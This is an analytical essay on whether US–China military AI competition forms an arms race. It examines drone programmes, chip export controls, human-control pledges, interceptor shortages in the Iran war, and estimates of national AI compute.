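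Michael Horowitz, who rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended heavily on circumstances. They were significantly more willing to support developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to support using them when that would protect American troops. His study, *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), was an early test of campaigners' argument that governments should ban the weapons because they offended the public conscience.

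This is a small-scale example of the action-reaction explanation, in which the researcher controlled the cause. It suggests that American leaders who respond to a rival's programme can expect more public support than leaders who start one unprompted. It also gives those leaders and their suppliers a reason to talk about rivals even when the rivals are doing little.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all respondents that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents also read a news article arguing for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, which made little difference to their views. Others read an article about the danger that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, which reduced their support for more spending on military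 AI. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating with China to avoid the dangers.

The two results are compatible. Horowitz's respondents learned something new about what other countries were doing. All of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents already knew about the race, so an article urging them to win it may have had little further effect. For the same reason, the later experiment cannot measure the effect of first hearing about a race.

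Public opinion depends on perceived accuracy as well as rivalry. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they thought the machines made more mistakes than human operators. A government could therefore win support without mentioning China, by showing that its weapons were accurate.

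All three studies asked Americans about hypothetical choices. They cannot show that public opinion has affected any Pentagon decision, and their results do not apply to China, where leaders do not need voters' approval to buy weapons.

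## Whether one side's moves cause the other's

Surveys can show that voters react to news of a rival's weapons. To find out whether governments do, researchers can reconstruct particular decisions, a method political scientists call process tracing. They first check the order of events, since a military parade cannot have caused a programme that began before it, although it may have hastened or enlarged the programme. They then look for evidence, preferably in records from the time, that decision-makers had the rival's move in mind. Finally, they ask what the decision-makers would have done if the rival had not acted. Nobody can observe that, but earlier plans, timetables and budgets are a fair guide.

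A handful of cases cannot show how strongly the two countries react to each other on average. The Beijing parade of 2025, the Replicator drone programme and the American chip controls should also favour the action-reaction explanation more than randomly chosen cases would, because journalists and officials have already described them as moves in a contest between the two countries.

### The Beijing parade and the Fury

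In September 2025 China paraded several models of drones designed to fly into battle alongside crewed fighters. American officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon concluded its own programme was behind and pressed US companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril began building a similar-looking aircraft, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China, according to the Times article in The Indian Express.

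But the Fury is much older than the parade. A small North Carolina company, Blue Force Technologies, had been developing it since 2019, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Acquires UAS Developer Blue Force Technologies*. The design came from a US Air Force Research Laboratory project to make a cheap unmanned opponent for fighter pilots to train against. Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* reported that the Air Force cancelled its requirement for such an aircraft in 2023 and abandoned the Fury. Anduril bought the company that September and revived the design.

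By then the Air Force wanted unmanned combat aircraft. In March 2023 its secretary announced a plan for at least 1,000 of them, roughly two for each of 500 crewed fighters, according to Airforce Technology. This became the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, and its funding rose sharply in spring 2024. Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to start production there in July 2026, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The company was already making the aircraft in small numbers in California. The Fury first flew in October 2025, too soon for the parade to have influenced its design.

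China's work goes back at least as far. It flew a prototype of the GJ-11, a stealthy unmanned combat aircraft, in 2013 and paraded the type in 2019. At the 2016 Zhuhai air show, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison and showed an animation of them destroying a missile launcher. In 2021 a state-owned company exhibited the FH-97, a drone that closely resembled the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, which had first flown two years earlier. Each country had therefore been able to watch the other's progress for years before the 2025 parade, so the parade did not start the competition and the Fury was not a response to it.

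At most, the parade explains why the Ohio factory started a few months early, and even that has other possible explanations. *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026) linked the US military's growing interest in unmanned aircraft to the success of such aircraft in Ukraine and Iran, and did not mention the parade. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry, because a working factory would have strengthened its bid for the Air Force's order. It was still competing with General Atomics for that order when production began, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory* (2026). Both companies received contracts in June, according to Military Times.

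Ohio's members of Congress will have reason to support orders for Anduril's Ohio factory whatever China does, because most of the jobs the company promised the state depend on those orders. Anduril promised 4,008 jobs, but the factory had only about 140 workers in July 2026. JobsOhio, the state's development corporation, is giving the company $310 million over ten years, more than a third of what Anduril has committed to spend. A tax credit could be worth another $450 million or more by 2055, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026).

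The dates almost rule out the parade as the cause of the Fury. It is less clear whether the parade sped up production. Several officials described alarm in Washington, but only one, speaking anonymously, linked that alarm to the factory's early start. The broader rivalry with China may well have motivated the Air Force's 2023 plan. But the aircraft began as a training target, and a company revived it after seeing a market for it, which fits the domestic and technological explanations better.

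### Replicator and China's numbers

American officials said openly that they had China in mind when they launched Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the programme on 28 August 2023 and promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass, which she described as "More ships. More missiles. More people" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). Officials planned the first version with US Indo-Pacific Command. Its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, has spoken of using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for the PLA, according to The Washington Times (2025).

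China's build-up does not explain the timing of Replicator, though. Hicks said that China had spent 20 years building a military to blunt American advantages, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). She announced Replicator eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By some estimates, the Ukrainians were using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon drew on their experience. Hicks would have had little reason to want thousands of drones for the Pacific without China's build-up, but she might have proposed more missiles or submarines to counter China's fleet if the war in Ukraine had not suggested drones.

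Hicks was reacting to China's stockpile of ships and missiles, not to Chinese AI. Replicator is therefore good evidence that the United States arms in response to China, but much weaker evidence for the militarisation claim, which requires a reaction to AI in particular. It also fits Huntington's account, in which the side with fewer weapons turns to a new kind, although the Pentagon meant the drones only to supplement its large ships and aircraft.

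The Pentagon's response was small for a problem that Hicks called urgent. It asked to move $300 million from other programmes, received $200 million from Congress for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. The total of $1 billion was less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's budget over those years.

It also delivered little by its deadline of August 2025. The Pentagon keeps the exact number delivered secret, but a former defence official said it was only in the hundreds. The known purchases include the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that Ukraine had already used extensively, and two Anduril drones, the Altius-600 and Ghost-X.

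Sources disagree about why Replicator fell short. Some industry sources told The Washington Times that Pentagon purchasing rules made the timetable almost impossible. Others blamed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, for favouring new companies whose products were still prototypes. A former official said the Trump administration gave the programme very low priority because it came from the Biden administration. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported that some systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and that some existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. This was the part of the programme that most needed AI, and without it even several thousand drones would have needed far more people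 to control them.

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator as a separate programme, dropping its name and managing office. It kept the programme's purpose and moved the work to DAWG, under Special Operations Command. It had already transferred the anti-drone part to an Army-led task force. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the change to stalled progress, criticism from Congress and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. But Paparo insisted that Replicator was "alive", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the new group would concentrate on larger attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). Larger drones can fly farther and so better suit the Pacific's distances.

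Replicator also shows what happens when domestic politics changes and the foreign threat does not. By the former official's account, the new administration first neglected the programme. It then asked for a vast increase in DAWG's budget for fiscal 2027. China's fleet did not shrink and then grow over that period, although the fighting in Iran may have strengthened the case for drones. Replicator is strong evidence for the action-reaction explanation of why the Pentagon wanted the drones, but spending and deliveries depended more on domestic politics and on what suppliers could make.

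### Chip controls and China's response

The American export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of one government's move provoking the other. In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington widened its controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States and barred sales of dual-use goods to the American military. It suspended the ban on the metals about a year later, during a trade truce.

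President Xi had already complained about the American policy in person when he met President Biden in Peru on 16 November 2024. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports him saying that "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's own phrase for its strict controls on a limited set of technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. The order of events and the evidence of intention both strongly suggest that one side's move caused the other's. But restrictions on metals are reprisals in a trade dispute, and imposing them does not make either side better armed.

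China's effort to make its own advanced chips could matter more to the military balance, but it began before the export controls. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Washington's decision to relax the rules provides a better test. If Chinese companies wanted domestic chips only because they could not get American ones, orders for H200 chips should have risen after the Trump administration allowed their sale to China under licence. But the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that there had been few orders while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that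 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

One possible explanation is that Chinese industrial policy now has its own momentum. Another is that Chinese buyers do not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They had some reason for caution, because on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In Richardson's model, a country eases off when its rival does, but a country that has learned to distrust its supplier may not. A temporary restriction can therefore have a lasting effect.

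US export controls could slow the PLA's work on AI by denying it chips. But they could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep China weak, which could lead them to spend more on the military. The PLA's requests for chips are not enough to establish how far the controls have slowed its AI work.

There is little evidence that the controls have led the PLA to spend more. Its published AI contracts increased between 2023 and 2024, but there is no comparable series from before October 2022, so the growth could have started earlier. Award notices also do not give a unit's reasons for buying. The largest military effect may come later and indirectly, if Chinese firms that grew by serving civilian customers supply the PLA with chips that Washington cannot withhold.

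The case is therefore strong evidence of action and reaction in trade policy and moderate evidence that American pressure sped up China's civilian chip industry. It is weak evidence of an arms race, because no known military build-up followed from the controls.

### Agreements on human control

The two governments also made several agreements on AI while they were tightening trade restrictions. At the meeting in Peru where Xi complained about the chip controls, he and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before. The pledge is not binding, and it does not rule out using AI in warning systems or in advice to leaders. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February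 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

President Trump continued the talks. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither step has any means of verification or enforcement and that neither would slow AI development in either country. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental war less likely by improving communication. According to the article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

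Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not cover a drone's choice of a single target, as the first version would. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

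Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed that the two governments agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He and Melanie Sisson of Brookings also want firm limits on AI around nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed their proposals.

Rivals in an arms race often cooperate, so these agreements are not evidence against one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their navies. The Soviet nuclear arsenal nevertheless grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. American leaders used the hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, which reduced one danger of the competition without slowing it. Bessent similarly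 said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with US–China competition in AI.

An agreement is better evidence against a race if it requires the governments to give up something they want. Neither the United States nor China is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the 2024 pledge probably did not require either to change its plans. A limit on the number or range of autonomous drones would be stronger evidence, because both militaries are buying them.

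Limits of that kind are becoming rarer in nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the main obstacles to replacing it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's nuclear build-up might leave the US arsenal too small. In that case, Washington was reacting to China's warheads and missiles rather than its AI. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on the combination of AI and nuclear weapons than on either alone. That could be because such agreements guard against accidents that both governments fear while leaving their forces intact.

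Governments discussed limits on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an agreement. The conference instead gave experts two years to draw up an international instrument and left them to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop".

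Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. American opposition is consistent with a fear of falling behind China, but Russia's opposition suggests that a government can oppose such rules for reasons that have little to do with the US–China rivalry. Trump's position also has a domestic explanation, since he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, including civilian uses.

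A government might sign a pledge that demands little of it, or resist a binding treaty, whether or not it is racing, so these steps do little to show which explanation is right. They do show that Washington and Beijing know how their military uses of AI could endanger each other, as one would expect in a security dilemma. That awareness is weak evidence for the action-reaction explanation, because neither government has yet given up a weapon it wanted in return for restraint by the other.

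## What recent wars show about stockpiles

The wars in Ukraine and Iran are the best available tests of the claim that capacity has displaced stockpiles. Since 2022 Ukraine has fought a larger army with drones that it designs, builds and modifies as the war goes on. In 2026 the United States had far more firepower and better AI than Iran, but still ran short of missiles while fighting it.

Five years after rejecting the phrase "AI arms race", Scharre (2026) draws on both wars in his Foreign Affairs article *Losing the War of the Future*. He argues that the United States is losing the technological lead it has relied on since the early Cold War. Its rivals could not easily copy stealth aircraft or precision weapons, but cheap drones need no special technology, and Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones. Most militaries will soon have similar tools, so he expects the advantage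 to go to those that adopt them best. He therefore accepts the part of the capacity claim about fielding, and thinks it matters less who invents a tool first.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine makes four million drones a year, according to Scharre, or about 330,000 a month. In 2023 it was using perhaps 10,000 a month. The US Army is acquiring 50,000, although the US economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. Drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties, and because they are always overhead, neither side can easily gather troops for an attack. At sea, Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years, using anti-ship missiles and explosive drone boats that cost about $300,000 each.

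A count of weapons in 2022 would not have predicted this, least of all at sea, where Ukraine had almost no warships. But AI played only a small part. Most drones still have a human pilot or follow simple instructions, such as flying between set points. The main exception is terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Some long-range drones also navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images.

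Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 50 of them close to their targets. If terminal guidance saves half of those, 75 arrive instead of 50. Without it, the unit would have to launch 150 drones to get the same result. The software makes each drone more effective, so it helps most when there are many drones to install it on.

Scharre does not report how much guidance raises the hit rate, how many drones Ukraine loses or how often it updates their software. His essay is good evidence that Ukraine can mass-produce drones, but weaker evidence that fast software changes or AI gave it an advantage.

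### AI and targeting in the war with Iran

The main campaign against Iran lasted 39 days, from 28 February to a ceasefire on 8 April 2026. US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Fighting resumed in the summer after a tentative truce in June broke down.

American planners used the Maven Smart System, which now includes large language models, to combine intelligence from many sources. AI also helped them rank targets and put together strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons sent on an attack. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. Fast planning was valuable because commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight.

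It is harder to say how much AI added. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but they worked from a long-standing list, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. AI may have helped more at that stage, when planners had to find targets that were not on the list, but Scharre does not compare the planners' speed or accuracy with earlier methods. AI also made at least one dangerous mistake, the false intelligence report that nearly led to war with China.

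Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. This did little harm to the bombing campaign, because US forces soon switched to cheap, plentiful short-range munitions. Their most serious shortage was of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. AI could save interceptors by helping to destroy Iranian launchers before they fired, but it could not replace interceptors once a missile was in the air.

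### How fast the missiles ran down

The United States and its allies fired about 5,197 munitions of 35 types in the first four days, according to *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. They still had deep stocks of 21 types, but the other 14, mostly interceptors and long-range missiles, ran down quickly. American and Gulf forces fired 943 Patriot interceptors in those four days, as many as the manufacturer makes in 18 months.

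| Weapon | American use against Iran | Made per year | Planned per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3 versions) | 1,596–1,697 by November | About 650, half for US forces | 2,000 |
| THAAD, an interceptor for ballistic missiles | About 175–220 by late July | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | More than 1,000 by April | Under 200 | More than 1,000 |

The production figures come from Park's CSIS analysis, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The Patriot estimate, also by CSIS, appears in Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem*, which puts the pre-war stock at 2,330.

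Missiles are easier to define than AI models, but the Pentagon keeps its inventories secret, so estimates of how many remain differ widely. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the United States had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left in July, down from 452 before the war. Days later, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cited people familiar with an official inventory, and their figure would leave about 90.

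The shortage apparently affected presidential decisions. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report from July that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate partly because interceptor stocks were low. At the start of August he called off another set of strikes. Cohen and colleagues' sources said that warnings about munitions had helped persuade some of his most hawkish advisers, but a senior official said the main reason was that Gulf allies feared Iranian retaliation against their energy plants. The two reasons are connected, because those allies were also worried about running out of interceptors. The White House and the Pentagon denied that the country lacked munitions.

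The Senate Appropriations Committee concluded that the year's operations "spotlight the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". It also criticised slow buying of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields".

The war made an old munitions shortage worse. Two months before it began, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that a shortage of missile-defence munitions would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces the problem to the 1990s, when the Pentagon began planning for short regional wars and urged defence companies to merge, and the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five. Munitions also tend to lose funding to ships and aircraft, which serve visibly for 30 years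 while missiles sit in bunkers.

### Stock, production and use

A force that starts with S missiles, receives p a day and fires u a day can keep firing for S/(u − p) days. If it receives at least as many as it fires, its stock never runs out.

Suppose a force has 2,000 interceptors and receives one a day, which is close to the American position with PAC-3 Patriots before the war. The table compares an intense war with a slow one.

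| | Firing 41 a day | Firing 3 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 50 days | 1,000 days |
| Stock doubled to 4,000 | 100 days | 2,000 days |
| Deliveries doubled to 2 a day | 51 days | 2,000 days |
| Rate of fire halved | 103 days | 4,000 days |

Doubling deliveries adds about a day to the intense war but doubles the length of the slow one. The rate of 41 a day is not extreme, since FPRI's figures imply that American batteries fired about 80 Patriots a day at the start of the war.

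Production expands too slowly to make much difference in a war that lasts weeks. Annual output of the newest Patriot missile rose from about 300 in early 2022 to 620 in 2025. One bottleneck is a heat-resistant fabric for rocket motors, which a single French company makes near Bordeaux. A new production line for it could open in 2028, according to Rzeczpospolita. Deliveries of most missiles in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would start in 2029 or 2030. In November, Trump said the country was making more munitions than ever. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reported that the surge was in capacity still under construction, and that the Pentagon, receiving about 20 Patriots a month, would need more than six years to replace those it had fired.

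A stock is what remains of earlier production, so stock and production capacity are not really alternatives. The US Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSM cruise missiles a year for a decade. It fired more than 1,100 of them at Iran, but Park still expected the stock to recover within about a year. Tomahawk orders averaged only 86 a year over a similar period, and Park did not expect that stock to recover until late 2030.

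The formula assumes steady use, so it is a poor guide to when a real force will run out. After 16 days of war, RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* warned that the US military was a month or less from using up its THAAD interceptors. The interceptors had not run out by July. Iran's attacks had fallen by 80 to 90% from their peak, and the April ceasefire then stopped most of the firing.

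Governments also stop before their stocks reach zero, because they need weapons for other wars. If the force in the example keeps 1,000 interceptors in reserve, it can fight the intense war for 25 days instead of 50. For the United States, the reserve is mainly for a possible war with China.

### Adaptation or inventory

A force can adapt by learning to use scarce weapons more sparingly. While fighting Yemen's Houthis, the US Navy learned to shoot down their drones and missiles with cheaper weapons, so it used fewer of its best interceptors. RUSI reported that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were astonished to see air defences "firing thoughtlessly", and it warned that firing eight Patriots at one drone was unsustainable. Better software could also help. IBCS, a command system that the United States and Poland are introducing, can save missiles by matching each one to a suitable target, according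 to Rzeczpospolita. In the example above, halving the rate of fire is worth slightly more than doubling the stock.

Cheap new weapons also help. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone perhaps $35,000, so shooting down Shaheds with Patriots is too expensive to sustain even when it works. Merops, a small interceptor drone, costs about $15,000.

Defenders of inventory as a measure can answer that cheap drones are themselves a stockpile. Iran built up thousands of drones and missiles before the war and used them to exhaust a smaller number of expensive interceptors, so counting weapons was a useful guide to that contest. Ukraine's drones matter because there are so many of them. And against ballistic missiles, there are "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD, according to Park in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Ukraine has adapted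 with great skill and makes four million drones a year, but it reportedly has few Patriots left and wants 300 more by this winter.

Both arguments are partly right, because the weapons differ. A drone takes little time to build and may be useless after a year in storage if the enemy has changed its jamming, so monthly output and the speed of modification are better measures than stockpile size. An interceptor takes years to order and build and stays useful for longer, so stockpile size matters more. Horowitz takes a similar middle position in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, saying that war is increasingly different but that this "doesn't mean that everything has changed".

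Neither war supports the strong form of the capacity claim, that the ability to develop and field AI counts for more than weapons. Ukraine did better than one would have predicted from counting weapons, but mainly through cheap hardware, fast production and foreign aid. The United States had the best AI in the Iran war and did not achieve its aims. This is only limited evidence against the claim, because bombing rarely topples a government, however well planners choose the targets.

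### The wars as a reason to arm

The two countries could also be arming because of these wars, even if they are not racing each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars let armies test military AI and spread it to others, which probably speeds up competition between the great powers. The paper judges the direction of this effect but does not measure its size.

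American officials and legislators cite both the recent wars and China as reasons to build up munitions stocks. In December the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, asked for another $45 billion to refill and expand them in 2026 and 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Pentagon seeks another $45 billion for munitions*. The Iran war had used up many of those munitions, but CSIS analysts call for larger stocks mainly because of a possible war with China. The Senate committee cites the year's operations and lists China first among America's adversaries, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

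The Pentagon launched the drone programmes Replicator and Drone Dominance before the Iran war, so that war cannot have caused either, although it may have increased the later request for $54.6 billion. Replicator drew on Ukraine's experience, so the wars help explain which weapons the Pentagon buys. It wants so many partly because of the rivalry with China.

The Chinese side is harder to judge. The 140 Chinese articles on military AI stop in 2022, too early to cover much of the war in Ukraine, and the researchers who studied the PLA's later requests excluded most requests for drones, where lessons from Ukraine would be most likely to appear. FPRI expects Chinese leaders to study how fast American missile stocks ran down and what that means for Taiwan, but this is an American inference about Chinese thinking and doesn't show that China has bought anything in response.

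Countries outside the US–China competition are arming as well. America's allies and partners have ordered nearly 1,900 of the newest Patriot missiles since 2020, and Poland has ordered 821 JASSM cruise missiles. Poland borders Ukraine and has no AI race with China, so Russia's war is a much more likely reason for its orders. These purchases weaken the claim that the AI race is driving militarisation, because similar build-ups are happening in countries outside that race.

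### What would differ in a war over Taiwan

The Iran war was a poor test of the weapons a war over Taiwan would require, because a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea. US forces used few or no long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran, so those stocks are largely intact, but CSIS expects them to shrink rapidly in a war against a strong navy. American ships also fired relatively few of their own interceptors, because they stayed far from most of Iran's targets. They would have to go much closer to the fighting to defend Taiwan.

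The plentiful short-range bombs would be less useful against China. Aircraft have to fly over enemy territory to drop them, which the United States could do in Iran after gaining control of the air. Chinese air defences would make that much more dangerous, so American forces would depend more on long-range missiles. They have depleted their stocks of these, including some missiles that came from the Pacific. Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026) quotes an analyst, Ari Cicurel, who thinks the United States could take 3.5 to 6 years to build the arsenal it needs.

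Drones would have a different value in a war over Taiwan than in Ukraine because the geography differs. Ukraine's pilots fly many small drones from just behind a land front, and its allies send supplies across land borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, too far for most small drones to cross. China could also blockade the island, which might stop drones made elsewhere from reaching its defenders. Taiwan's stocks on the first day would therefore matter more than Ukraine's did, even if American factories could produce millions of drones.

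China would be a much stronger industrial opponent than Iran. The Chinese company DJI dominates the commercial market that small military drones grew out of, and American-made drones still often contain Chinese parts. China also produces 98% of the world's gallium, which is used in radars and missile electronics. An enemy that controls such supplies can reduce p in the formula as well as raise u.

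The American lead in AI would be smaller too. Scharre expects that within months the Chinese military will have models as capable as those the United States used against Iran. The PLA would still have to learn to use them, and it has not fought a war since 1979, when it performed poorly against Vietnam. Park thinks this lack of experience may help deter China until American stocks recover. Recent combat experience is part of a military's ability to use new weapons, but neither missile counts nor AI benchmarks measure it.

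## Measuring the capacity to develop AI

Analysts judge a country's capacity to develop AI from inputs, such as chips, electricity, researchers and money, and from outputs, such as papers, patents and models. The United States is well ahead of China on chips, money and the best models, while China is ahead on electricity, patents and papers. Which country leads overall therefore depends on which of these a measure includes and how much weight it gives each one.

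### Chips and computing power

Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, is probably the most closely studied input. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip.

Estimates of China's total AI computing power are rough. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026) added up the chips that China had imported legally, smuggled in, made or rented in foreign data centres, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, started from demand. He estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services needed the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips in use are busy only about 55% of the time, so these services would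 need 431,000 H100s, and training adds another 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, which gives a total of about 2.8 million.

The two writers did not compare notes until they had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates are very uncertain. Corvino thought that 10 to 30% of the chips might be operating, which would put the total between 5.6 million (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%). Zakaria was confident only of being within an order of magnitude.

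The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives a higher and more recent figure of 4.6 million, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report by the Russian trade site ServerNews. About a million of these are in foreign data centres. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it coming from American-designed chips.

The United States has many times more AI compute than China, though estimates of the ratio differ. IFP puts it at about 16 to 1 between the leading American and Chinese AI companies, including compute the Chinese companies rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a 9 to 1 advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the US company Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than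 two-fifths of IFP's estimate of China's total compute.

Satellite images provide a partial check. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The researchers measured the site's cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the chips could use. They compared the result with the capacity of the local substation and the backup generators, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

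National totals don't show how countries use their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together have less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs other companies' services, so a country could have a large total and still be unable to train a leading model. Operations per second also don't measure memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

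Counting chips without converting them to a common unit of computing power is even worse. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips" and could simply connect more of them. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this figure probably includes chips for cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI.

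### Electricity, researchers and money

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*) and added more than eight times as much generating capacity in 2025 (Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). Both figures are easy to obtain, but they are poor measures of a country's capacity to develop AI because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity.

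Electricity can partly make up for poor chips, as when Huawei links more chips into each system and supplies them with more power. But Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would have only about 40% of its compute. China is short of chips rather than power. If it had enough chips, its electricity supply would be a much better guide to its capacity to develop AI, especially as Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

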